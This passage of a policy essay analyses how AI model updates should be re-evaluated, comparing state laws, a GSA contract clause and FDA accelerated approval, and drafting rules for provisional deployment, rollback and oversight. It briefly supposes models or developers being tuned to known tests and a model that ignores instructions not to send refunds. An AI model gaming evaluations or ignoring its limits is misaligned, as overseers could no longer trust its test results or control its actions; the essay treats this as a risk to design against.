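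Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that closely tracks the definitions and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds a yearly outside audit starting a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

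The auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework, so they could check whether it applied its own test for substantial modifications, which outsiders can't easily check at present. But the audit may come too late. If version 2 came out in February and version 3 replaced it in June, an audit the following January would find a missed re-evaluation of version 2 seven months after it was replaced.

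The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The speed of change is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, since they would soon be out of date. It is a weaker reason to let developers publish the report on the day of release, because a legislature could require the report 30 days earlier without predicting anything about the technology.

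### A contract clause for federal agencies

A large customer can use a contract to require what the law doesn't. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, has written a clause for contracts in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final text includes changes that industry groups had requested, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) describes the process.

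Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, sets out what the clause requires when a model changes:

- Before it discontinues or replaces a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor alongside it. This period must last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- If the contractor identifies a material change that makes the model less accurate or truthful, or weakens its safeguards, it must notify the agency within seven calendar days. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects.
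- The agency may run its own automated benchmarks on the system that its staff actually use.

When the update is a major version, as in the running example, the agency can stay on version 1 for 30 days while it tests version 2. The right to run benchmarks is also valuable, because most of the companies in the *Silent Updates* scorecard have terms of service that may restrict benchmarking. GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley.

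The protection is limited because it requires only "reasonable efforts" and includes a right to test version 2 but not to refuse it. Zava advises private customers who copy the clause to make sure they can still reject a successor that fails. A contractor that resells another company's model has even weaker duties. When that company retires the model, the contractor must pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

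The seven-day notice may also arrive too late to help. OpenAI concluded on 27 April 2025 that its GPT-4o update was misbehaving. Under a clause like this one, notice would have been due by 4 May, five days after OpenAI had restored the earlier version for free users. Because the seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, a contractor that doesn't look for problems may never have to give notice.

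### What developers require of themselves

Where the law lets developers decide which changes matter, their own policies become the effective rule. The first such policies, from 2023 and 2024, set numerical thresholds for retesting. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) more than doubled. Anthropic set the threshold at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at a sixfold one, and both added a check every three months for progress from fine-tuning. All three companies have since rewritten their policies.

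Thresholds like these can catch a large jump in ability, but they are poorly suited to ordinary updates. The fine-tuning that weakened Tiny Aya's safeguards in Korean needed only a small fraction of the computing used to train a model from scratch. A check every three months would catch such a change eventually, but users could have had the weakened model for most of those three months.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a staged approach, in which the company now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Staged review lets a company learn from a model in real use while the public stays on the old version. This also works for updates if the company puts them through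 the same stages rather than relying on the original model's review.

The post also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Such a system can suspend a model quickly, but rolling back to an earlier version can take longer. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day.

Developers also decide how long a fallback version remains available. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers that one snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. Zava calculates that this gave them 61 days, enough to test the successor for 30 days and still have 31 left. But a customer who discovered a fault in the successor in December could no longer return to that snapshot. OpenAI was also due to shut down its Evals tools, which its customers used to test models, on 30 November, so some customers had to rebuild their tests while checking new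 versions.

### Which rules cover the interval

In the table, "the interval" is the time from when version 2 is ready until its re-evaluation ends. Under almost all of these rules, the developer or contractor is the first to judge whether a change is large enough to matter. None of the provisions described here requires a developer to keep version 1 ready for rollback once version 2 has fully replaced it.

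| Rule | What counts as a large enough change | What must happen before release | What may run in the interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | New conformity assessment | Version 1 only | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, planned change | None, if the change stays within the limits of the first assessment | No new conformity assessment | Either version | Same dates |
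| EU code, deliberate change | One that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Full risk assessment and updated report | Version 1 only | Voluntary; Commission has had powers to enforce the Act since August 2026 |
| EU code, reference model loses its status | Not applicable; the newer model is already on sale | Not applicable | The newer model, for up to six months | Same |
| California | "Substantially modified", by the developer's own test | Published report | Not covered; version 2 may run once the report is out | In force |
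| New York | As in California | As in California | Not covered | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois | Closely follows California and New York | Similar duties, with yearly audits later | Probably not covered | From January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| GSA clause, replacement of a model | Any major or minor version | Reasonable efforts to give 30 or 15 days' access to both versions | Version 1, with version 2 available for testing | In effect since October 2026 |
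| GSA clause, harmful change to a model in use | A material loss of performance, truthfulness or safeguards | Nothing; notice follows within seven days of discovery | Not covered | Same |
| OpenAI's staged review | A model's move to a wider group of users | Review before each move | Version 2 among staff, version 1 for the public, if updates go through the stages | Company policy |

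## When provisional authorization of an updated model is defensible

Current rules mostly let the developer decide whether an update runs while evaluators test it. A legislature or a large customer could instead decide in advance to hold every significant update until the evaluators clear it, let it run provisionally, or ask only for notice. Each approach has supporters, although most public debate has been about new models rather than updates.

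### Holding the update back

In May 2026, the White House was considering government testing of new models. According to the advocacy group Encode AI, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, said that models that create security vulnerabilities might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes in detail how such a system could work, based mainly on US aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training any model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and again before deploying it. The regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements, and the developer would run experiments to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would then repeat a sample of the experiments, perhaps without telling the developer in advance which ones. A developer that changed the model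 before approval would have to redo a large share of the tests it had already finished.

Salvador defends this partly by arguing that the alternatives are weak. Disclosure informs the public about a risk but doesn't stop a company from taking it. Liability might, but victims would have to prove negligence in a technology that even its makers poorly understand, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it paid them. A developer could also defend itself by showing that it did what the rest of the industry does, so it would have little reason to invent better safeguards. But a company that will soon need approval for its next model has a reason to behave well with its current one.

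For updates there is a simpler argument, which is that version 1 still works. Users who wait lose only the improvement.

Biranchi Poudyal, who researches AI governance at Charles Darwin University in Australia, argues in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, 2026) that universities should require renewed approval when an update materially changes a tool's educational purpose, its influence on assessment or the arrangements for human oversight. Suppose a university approves a tool that drafts a lecturer's feedback, and an update lets it propose grades too. The lecturer still has to click "Confirm", but the software has already suggested the mark and the reasons for it. A better score on the vendor's own tests wouldn't remove the need for new approval, because the university approved the tool only for feedback. While the university decides, the lecturer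 could keep using the old version and grade by hand.

### Letting it run provisionally

Even Salvador, who has one of the most detailed plans for licensing AI, would provisionally authorize safety fixes. A developer who fine-tunes a certified model to fix a weakness would have to notify the regulator. Depending on how significant the change is, evaluators would then run a sample of the tests while the model "continues to be deployed". Salvador accepts that such a change could do harm, by accident or on purpose, but still thinks deployment should not generally pause for it.

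CERRE worries that frequent reassessments would discourage developers from improving their products, which supports a wider version of this argument. It is cautious even about its own suggestion to check accumulated small updates periodically, because the checks would add compliance work. Provisional deployment would let developers release updates without waiting for re-evaluation, but they would still have to do the compliance work, so it addresses only part of CERRE's concern.

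A middle course is to give a few chosen users the model first. Frazier and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, have called for a "kick the tires" period before release. Lawfare likens it to a White House plan under which developers could voluntarily give the government and trusted partners early access to find and patch vulnerabilities before public release. According to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the US framework now allows up to 30 days for this review, which is also the period in the running example. They warn that businesses that rely on these models may have to wait longer for new capabilities.

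### Asking only for notice

Some US officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. The case for withholding that power is partly economic. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that mandatory vetting would probably do little for security while harming innovation and competition. Salvador lists the effect of regulatory delay on America's lead in AI among the hardest problems for a licensing scheme. But an agency may get faster with practice, as the FDA did. Its median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the number of approvals rose.

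Other critics worry more about political power. The Cato Institute (2026) predicts that an FDA for AI would punish companies that had fallen out of favour, and considers this power especially dangerous when an agency holds it over products that people use to express themselves. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites China, where developers at first only had to register their algorithms after release. Registration turned into licensing when regulators began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology.

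On 1 March 2024, India's government told platforms to seek "explicit permission" before deploying "under-tested and unreliable" AI models. A hold on deployment is hard to defend if nobody can tell which models it covers. Foreign technology companies questioned whether the rule could work, according to ISAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* reported that a new advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement.

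The political objection is serious against a government licence, but much weaker against a hospital or bank that declines to run version 2 for a month, since neither can stop the developer from selling to everyone else. Giving notice helps only people who can act on it. A customer with access to both versions can wait for the re-evaluation results, but a job applicant ranked by version 2 usually can't.

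### Where the comparison with drugs holds

The biggest difference from accelerated approval is that users already have a good alternative in version 1, which is also the best reason to hold an update back.

Rolling back a model can be much faster than withdrawing a drug, which favours provisional deployment. But a drug reaches patients one prescription at a time, while OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update in a day, so a bad model can reach far more people before anyone notices the fault. Rollback also can't recover stolen data or withdraw advice that someone has already followed.

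The comparison is also weak on consent. Gravely ill patients can choose to accept a drug's extra risks, but many people harmed by an AI model never chose to use it. Poudyal mentions a study in which seven programs for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers. The study is old and is weak evidence about current detectors, but an update that shifts a detector's threshold could still lead to misconduct proceedings against students who had no say in whether the detector was used.

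A company that lets people download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them as a drug maker can recall a drug, because no inspector could collect all the copies of a file. Salvador recounts how, in 1937, a company shipped 633 crates of a medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze. More than 100 people died, but the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved the 234 gallons that remained.

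A drug's clinical trials can take up to a decade, but most tests of a model run far faster once someone has written them. If testing takes only weeks, users lose little by waiting, which favours holding the update. But a short testing period also limits how long a bad update would run if the developer released it provisionally.

The last difference is that drug approval works with large samples and well-defined risks, and AI so far has neither. This is one of several doubts that Salvador reports from Carpenter and Ezell's paper on an FDA for AI. Another is that regulators may set their standards by the worst harm they have already seen and miss a new kind. Regulators would also depend on test results that the developer could falsify, and there might be too many developers to supervise.

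Salvador thinks the last of these is manageable because few companies can afford to train the largest models. That may change, since the same report cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities found at its threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The doubt about evidence is the most damaging to a policy of holding updates, because a 30-day wait protects people only if the tests can find what is wrong with the update.

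### A decision test

We can express these considerations as one inequality. Suppose re-evaluation takes T days, version 2 fails it with probability p, and removing version 2 from service after a failure takes another W days (the withdrawal delay). If version 2 is good, it brings a gain of b a day over version 1. If it is bad, it does h more harm a day than version 1 and causes an expected irreversible loss of L.

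If the developer holds a good update back, users miss the gain for T days. They lose nothing after that, because the evaluators clear the update and it goes into service anyway. If the developer releases a bad update provisionally, it does harm during the T days of testing and the W days of removal. Provisional deployment is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p)bT > p[h(T + W) + L]

As an illustration, let T = 30, p = 0.05, b = 1, h = 5 and L = 0, so that a bad update does five times as much harm per day as a good one does good.

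| Withdrawal delay (W) | Expected gain | Expected loss | Is provisional deployment worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 28.5 | 8 | Yes |
| 84 days | 28.5 | 28.5 | Break-even |
| 900 days | 28.5 | 232.5 | No |

The FDA took roughly 900 days to end Makena's approval after proposing to do so. With a delay that long, the same update goes from clearly worthwhile to clearly not worthwhile.

A large enough irreversible loss, L, can also make provisional deployment not worthwhile. When W is 2 days, this happens once L exceeds 410, the amount a good update would gain in 410 days.

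That limit depends heavily on how long testing takes. If the evaluators needed three days, an L above 32 would justify waiting. If they needed three years, as with many cancer drugs, L would have to exceed about 15,300. Provisional authorization is easier to defend for drugs in this respect, because waiting would withhold a possible benefit for years.

Testing should still be quick. Once version 2 is running, each extra day of testing adds 0.25 to the expected harm without benefiting users, because a good update would also stay in service after a prompt test. But the developer may prefer the extra day if version 2 earns it more money.

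The evaluators can plan T, the developer can measure most of W by practising a rollback, and a side-by-side trial gives a rough estimate of b. Estimating h is harder, because faults may go unreported and the harm may fall on people outside the trial.

The hardest values to estimate are p and L. Nobody has followed enough ordinary updates to estimate p. L combines a very small chance with a very large harm, and Salvador found no reliable way to put probabilities on most large-scale risks from AI. It can help to calculate the value of p above which provisional deployment stops being worthwhile, which is about 16% in the first row of the table. Evaluators may be able to judge whether p is below 16% even if they can't tell 4% from 6%.

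Adding up gains and harms also hides who benefits and who is harmed. A lecturer's ten saved minutes and a student's false accusation of cheating go into the same sum. A university could correct for this by giving more weight to harm that falls on people who had no choice. If it quadrupled h to 20, the expected loss with a two-day withdrawal delay would be 32, which exceeds the gain of 28.5, so it should hold back the update.

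### Four kinds of update

The table applies the test to four cases, again with invented inputs. T is 30 days throughout.

| Update | p | b | h | W | L | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent security fix | 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 540 | 32 | Deploy provisionally |
| Routine quality update | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5.7 | 8 | Hold |
| Large capability gain | 0.10 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 2,000 | 135 | 264 | Hold |
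| Open-weight release | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 365 | 0 | 28.5 | 98.75 | Hold |

**Urgent security fix.** When attackers are already exploiting version 1, b is mostly the harm that the fix prevents. With these numbers, deploying the fix would be justified even if it had a 60% chance of failing the re-evaluation. This applies only to the fix itself, because new features in the same release would add risk and users don't need them urgently.

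CERRE points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. The guidance suggests that the developer first check whether the update opens new routes for attackers, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes how likely or damaging the known risks are. If a filter outside the model can block the attack for a month, b falls sharply and the developer may be able to hold version 2 after all.

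**Routine quality update.** Small, frequent updates benefit least from early release, although they seem the most obvious candidates for it. With these inputs, holding the update is better if p is above 3.6%, and releasing it is better if p is below. A developer could not determine from existing data which is the case, but little is at stake either way.

Shortening the testing makes more sense. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can often reuse their task definitions, scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but need new evidence about the model's outputs when the model changes materially. How much they retest should depend on the stakes and on how opaque the change is. Some checks take very little effort. For example, a developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new version to see whether an unchanged safety classifier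 now raises more false alarms, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends. If re-evaluation took three days, users would lose at most 0.6 by waiting, and developers would have little reason to avoid the delay.

**Large capability gain.** Without L, the expected loss would be 64 and the developer should release the update provisionally. The decision therefore depends on L, which nobody can estimate well. An L of 2,000 could represent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of 2 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, L would be 200, the expected loss would fall to 84, and early release would be worthwhile. Past incidents are a poor guide to which probability is more accurate, because the concern is about something the model could not do before. Since L is so uncertain and the wait is only 30 days, holding the update seems the better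 default.

Giving trusted partners early access would improve the odds. It would lower L if defenders can patch their systems before the public gets the model, and it would give some users part of the benefit during the wait.

Carpenter and Ezell's doubts matter here because the inequality assumes that the tests catch every bad update. Suppose they catch only a share s, and that a missed bad update causes the same irreversible loss whether it is released now or a month later. The extra expected loss from releasing early rather than holding is then p[hT + s(hW + L)]. With the numbers in the table, holding is no longer worthwhile once s drops below about 37%. But that is a poor reason to release the model early, because if evaluators miss most bad updates, their approval after 30 days is weak evidence that release is safe at all.

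For an **open-weight release**, W is how long people keep using their downloaded copies. The table assumes a year, far longer than the 84 days at which this update breaks even. L may also be higher because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the safeguards away, though it is lower if equally capable weights are already public. The developer can avoid most of the problem by running version 2 on its own servers during the re-evaluation and publishing the weights afterwards. Users then get most of the benefit, and the developer can still roll back the update.

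The case for releasing an urgent fix early is weaker when people have already downloaded the model. With the security inputs from the table and W at 365, the expected gain is 540 and the expected loss is 395. Early release is still worthwhile, but only if enough people install the fix, and even then attackers can keep their copies of version 1.

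## How an interim-deployment rule should be designed

The decision test shows when an update is worth running early, but the developer supplies most of the test's inputs and may get them wrong. A rule therefore has to limit the damage from a bad estimate. The rule below keeps version 1 in service until version 2 passes its re-evaluation. Version 2 may run earlier only under a provisional authorization, on the terms set out in the draft clauses.

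The "approver" in these clauses is whoever approved version 1, such as a regulator or a hospital committee. A legislature could put the clauses in a statute, and a customer could put them in a contract. *Update Opacity* (2026) similarly points out that an organization could voluntarily adopt the EU AI Act's approach to systems that change. The numbers in the clauses fit the running example and would need adjusting for other cases.

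### Entry: which changes need re-evaluation

The developer reports every change to the model or to its instructions, filters, tools and permissions, and runs the approver's screening tests before release. A change needs re-evaluation if it is on the approver's list or if the test results differ from version 1's by more than a set amount. The approver decides doubtful cases.

Current rules mostly leave this decision to the developer, a limitation that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also points out. A company can call a change minor to avoid a re-evaluation. Even a careful company can misjudge a change's significance, because the size of an update is a poor guide to its effects. The clause therefore puts the screening tests before the classification.

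The list covers changes that matter regardless of the screening result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, includes new tasks, new users and wider authority to act, as well as fine-tuning and new parts. It accepts targeted tests for minor changes and reserves renewed evaluation for changes to things like core behaviour. For a general assistant, the list might include any retraining, any tool that can spend money, and any new group of users such as children.

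Screening takes little effort, but it raises false alarms. If the screening has 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of flagging a harmless update, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and most harmless updates would go to re-evaluation. Cutting the chance to 0.25% per measure lowers the total to about 5%, but the tests will miss more small but real changes. Developers may also tune their models to tests they know. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, which they expect to reduce the problem but not end it.

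A re-evaluation can reuse some earlier evidence. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with an expiry date, the exact configuration it came from and a list of what it depends on. A change then cancels only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, if a refund assistant runs behind a separate server that rejects any refund over $100, whatever the model writes, tests of that server remain valid when the model changes, but tests of whether the model recognizes fraudulent requests do not. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has validated the scheme. It also works better for separate components than within a model, because narrow fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour. After any retraining, the approver should therefore assume that all evidence about the model's own answers needs renewing.

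### Entry: testing under way before release

> Before version 2 reaches users, it passes a minimum set of tests for severe faults. The evaluators have begun the re-evaluation, and they have the exact snapshot, an agreed test plan, and enough staff and computing power to finish by day 30.

This clause has the best support from drug data. Cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials were already running when they received accelerated approval took about half as long as the others to convert to regular approval, though their sponsors may also have been better prepared. FDA considers prompt trials especially important for drugs with considerable toxicity, because a longer wait exposes more patients to it. The plan also needs an end date, because Makena's trial started early and still took almost nine years.

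FDA also says it should not consider accelerated approval when a proper confirmatory trial would be infeasible. The equivalent here is an update that nobody yet knows how to test, perhaps because it gives the model an ability for which no tests exist. The developer should hold back such an update because the re-evaluation could not produce a result by day 30.

The minimum tests should focus on faults that would do serious harm within 30 days. They should include checks of dangerous abilities, refusals in every language the service offers, and whatever the update was supposed to fix.

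The clause delays release while the evaluators prepare, which a small developer may find hard to afford. This objection is weaker than it is for small drug companies, because a developer with a working version 1 already has income from it.

### Scope: one snapshot, few users and a running fallback

> The authorization covers one snapshot of the model, with its instructions, filters and tools, on named servers. At most 5% of users receive the snapshot, and only if they opt in. It may not take irreversible actions. Version 1 keeps running, and the developer has shown that it can return every user to that version within four hours.

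The snapshot condition prevents the developer from replacing version 2 while the evaluators are testing it. The condition has to specify more than the model's name, because the same model can behave differently on different companies' servers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own service lacks. Numerical precision can also affect a model's answers, but only one of the seven hosting companies they examined disclosed the precision at which it runs each model.

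Other hosts can also keep a model in use after its developer stops offering it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. That was an ordinary retirement, but the same delay would be dangerous after a failed re-evaluation. The developer should give version 2 only to hosts that have agreed to the four-hour deadline.

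Limiting the number of users shrinks the expected gain and the expected harm together, so it can't justify a release whose expected harm exceeds its expected gain. But it does cap the loss if someone has badly underestimated the risk. Suppose the service handles 10 million conversations a day and version 2 gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000. A full release would produce 100 such conversations a day, and a 5% release would produce five.

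A smaller release also slows detection. If users report only 1% of these cases, a full release yields about one report a day and a 5% release yields one every 20 days. The evaluators' own tests therefore have to find the rare faults, and the approver shouldn't treat a month without reports as evidence of safety.

Restricting what version 2 may do can make interim deployment more worthwhile if it removes much of the harm and little of the benefit. For example, version 2 could draft refunds while version 1 or a person sends them. Srivastava argues that a mechanism outside the model must enforce such limits. An instruction not to send refunds would not stop version 2 if it ignored instructions.

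To have a working fallback, the developer must keep more than a copy of the version 1 model file. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, points out that reproducing the earlier service also requires the matching data definitions and settings. For an assistant, these would include its instructions, filters and tool connections. Srivastava would credit a safeguard only if someone has shown that it works under realistic failure, which here means practising the rollback with real traffic.

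Running two versions takes extra computing power, but the 5% limit keeps the extra amount small. Version 1 already serves 95% of users, so the developer needs only enough spare capacity to move the other 5% back to it. After a full release, the developer would have to keep enough idle capacity to run almost the entire old service.

### Time: a deadline with automatic lapse

> The authorization ends at noon on day 30, and users return to version 1 unless version 2 has passed. Applying for an extension does not prolong the authorization. The approver may grant one extension of up to 15 days if a specified test would settle an open result. The approver then publishes its reasons and the total time allowed.

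The EU's conditional drug authorizations also lapse automatically unless the company has applied for renewal on time. If it has, the authorization "shall remain valid until a decision is adopted", according to the wording quoted in PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*.

Translarna (ataluren), a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how long that can take. Its effectiveness was uncertain when the EU authorized it in 2014, according to EMA's *Translarna*. In September 2023, EMA's expert committee recommended against renewal. The company appealed, the Commission asked for another look at the data, and the committee gave the same advice in January, June and October 2024. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, according to Muscular Dystrophy UK. That was 18 months after the first negative opinion and more than ten years after the EU first granted the authorization, which was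 meant to be renewed annually.

The clause therefore separates applying for more time from receiving it. It also requires the approver to publish the total extension time, because a series of short extensions can look cautious but add up to years, as happened with boscalid.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues heard two objections when they asked companies, insurers and other experts about ending accelerated approvals automatically. The first was that FDA would lose the flexibility to keep a useful drug on sale when its trial is late for a good reason. The second was that regular re-reviews would strain an agency that has recently lost staff. They prefer re-reviews aimed at the drugs whose benefits are most uncertain.

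The flexibility objection is strong for drugs. EMA acknowledged that Translarna's patients had a high unmet need, and an automatic lapse could have taken the drug away before anyone had judged the evidence. If version 2's approval lapses, however, its users go back to a product that has passed its evaluation. If the lapse was wrongful, they go without the improvements for some days, until version 2 passes too.

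### Ending: failure criteria and rollback before the hearing

Before day 0, the approver, the evaluators and the developer record which results will end the authorization. If one occurs, the developer rolls back within four hours. A named person outside the developer may also order a rollback after a serious incident. The developer can then have one hearing within ten days, held by someone who took no part in the order.

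Writing the criteria in advance leaves less room for disputes like those over how large Avastin's effect had to be and over Oncopeptides reclassifying patients after it saw Pepaxto's results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues similarly want FDA to announce in advance what change in patients' health would count as meaningful.

Choosing the criteria involves a trade-off. Suppose the evaluators run 3,000 tests for severe failures, and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for a good version and 1 in 500 for a bad one.

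| Failures allowed | Chance that the good version fails | Chance that the bad version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 6% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 45% |

Allowing no failures would reject a good update about a quarter of the time, and allowing five would accept nearly half the bad ones. Because version 1 works, rejecting a good update mainly causes delay, so allowing one failure is reasonable. The criteria should also specify who confirms a failure, since automatic checkers make mistakes. If the tests are incomplete on day 30, the update has not passed.

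Someone outside the developer needs access to the re-evaluation results as they arrive. In clinical trials, a monitoring board can examine interim data and decide whether the trial should continue. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that patients who take the same drug outside the trial lack this protection. Version 2's ordinary users would also lack it if only the developer saw the early results.

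FDA normally holds the hearing before it withdraws approval. Pepaxto shows the advantage of stopping sales first, because its sponsor had already stopped selling it in the US and no new American patients were exposed to the drug during the long dispute. The clause allows only one hearing, much as FDA now intends to refuse a second advisory committee meeting on the same questions.

An official might misuse the power to stop a model, for example to punish a company. The clause limits this risk by allowing the order only after a serious incident and having someone else decide the appeal. The order should also lapse after 14 days unless the hearing confirms it. The approver should publish the procedure before anyone needs it, to avoid a backlash like the one over Elevidys.

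Customers must also be able to see that an authorization has ended. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a public, tamper-evident log that software can read, so that regulators, insurers and operators all see the same status. A hospital's system could check the log each morning and block any version whose authorization had ended.

### Incentives: fees, a bond and no second chance while late

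The developer pays a daily fee, which doubles each day, whenever the evaluators are waiting for something it must provide. It also posts a bond, which it loses if it misses a rollback deadline, hides an incident or supplies the wrong snapshot. It gets no new provisional authorization while a re-evaluation is overdue.

The automatic lapse removes much of the gain from delay, because version 2's extra income stops on day 30. Until then, a developer that fears a bad result still gains from a slow test. If version 2 earns an extra $1 million a month and has a 50% chance of failing, each day's delay is worth about $17,000 to the developer. A fee that starts at $5,000 and doubles daily passes that amount on the third day. The fee should double because the approver doesn't know how much the developer gains. Reluctant and disorganized developers would be charged the same fee, so the bond should cap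 it.

The developer should get its bond back if version 2 fails re-evaluation, provided the developer did not hide any faults. If the bond were returned only when version 2 passed, the developer would have another reason to hide a fault.

Collecting the money in advance avoids a problem with contracts that promise refunds for poor results. Insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that some manufacturers had cancelled such contracts when their drugs did badly. But a bond ties up cash, which a start-up can spare less easily than a large developer.

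Sarepta's record is the main evidence from drug regulation for refusing new authorizations. After Exondys 51, the company won accelerated approval for other Duchenne drugs on similarly thin evidence, and their confirmatory trials ran late too. Refusing those approvals might have produced the trials sooner, but it would also have kept the drugs from boys with few alternatives. For AI, refusing new authorizations also stops a developer from replacing an overdue version 2 with version 3 and starting a new 30-day period.

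### Reporting: incidents, progress and failures

The developer reports serious incidents within 24 hours, and the evaluators report progress weekly. The approver publishes the final results within ten days of the end of the re-evaluation, including results for versions that failed or that the developer withdrew.

If re-evaluation results are published, customers who can choose between versions could turn away from one that did badly, as doctors did from cancer drugs after negative trials were published. Some details would help attackers, and the approver can delay publishing those until the developer has fixed the fault.

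Kaltenboeck and colleagues suggest that FDA publish an "after-action report" when a confirmatory trial fails, explaining why the early measure was misleading. This would probably need a change in the law, because FDA must keep confidential much of what companies tell it during drug development. An AI rule can avoid the problem by making publication of such reports a condition of the authorization from the start.

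The reports would also show how often ordinary updates fail, which is the most important input to the decision test. If 10 of the first 200 updates failed, the estimated failure rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 9%. That would be precise enough to decide in the example where provisional deployment stops being worthwhile at a failure rate of 16%.

Developers may still miss or conceal faults. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith for research or oversight, provided they disclose their methods and notify the developer. Without such protection, most developers' terms of service could discourage these tests.

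### Five hard cases

**Urgent security fixes.** If attackers are exploiting version 1, the developer should be able to release the fix to everyone on the day it passes the minimum tests. The authorization should last seven days and cover only the fix. If the fix then fails its re-evaluation, rolling back to version 1 would reopen the hole, so the developer must name a different fallback in advance, such as version 1 with the vulnerable tool switched off. If no safe fallback exists, the approver should compare the expected harm of suspending the service with that of keeping the faulty fix.

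**Many small updates.** The screening tests should compare every update with the last fully evaluated version, as well as with its immediate predecessor. Suppose that accuracy starts at 90% and, as in the earlier case, 20 updates each lower it by 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 fresh test cases for each version, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about 0.4 points, so no single drop would stand out, but the total drop of two points would. With only 1,000 cases, chance shifts the difference by about 1.3 points, and even the total drop could go unnoticed.

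The developer must keep the old version working for this comparison. The approver should also require a full re-evaluation at least once a year, because the screening will miss some changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that systems that keep learning during use can improve while drifting away from their validated limits. The developer could freeze a snapshot of such a system each week and screen it like any other update.

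**Customers who depend on version 2.** Kaltenboeck and colleagues found that patients often don't know that their drug has only accelerated approval, and a withdrawal can take them by surprise. Users should therefore know, when they choose version 2, that its approval is temporary and when it ends. If the approval lapses or version 2 fails for a reason that poses little danger, the approver could give existing users 14 days to finish their work but admit no new ones. If version 2 has a serious fault, the approver should end everyone's access immediately. This will sometimes be hard on businesses that built products around version 2, but they could have kept version 1 as a backup.

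**Released weights.** A developer can't roll back downloaded copies, so the rule offers provisional authorization only for a hosted version, and the developer has to wait for the re-evaluation before releasing the weights. Researchers who want to study the weights would wait 30 days, although the approver could give some of them early access as evaluators. The approver could also waive the wait if equally capable weights are already public.

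*Certified Safe* recounts that American law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug in 1938, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A longer limit gives a regulator more time but doesn't settle what happens when that time runs out. Version 2's interim approval should lapse at the deadline even if the approver is at fault, because users need a tested product regardless of who caused the delay.

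The developer shouldn't bear all the consequences when the approver misses its re-evaluation deadline. The approver should refund the application fee, disclose publicly that it missed the deadline, and let a second accredited evaluator finish the work. The overdue re-evaluation shouldn't count against the developer's next application.

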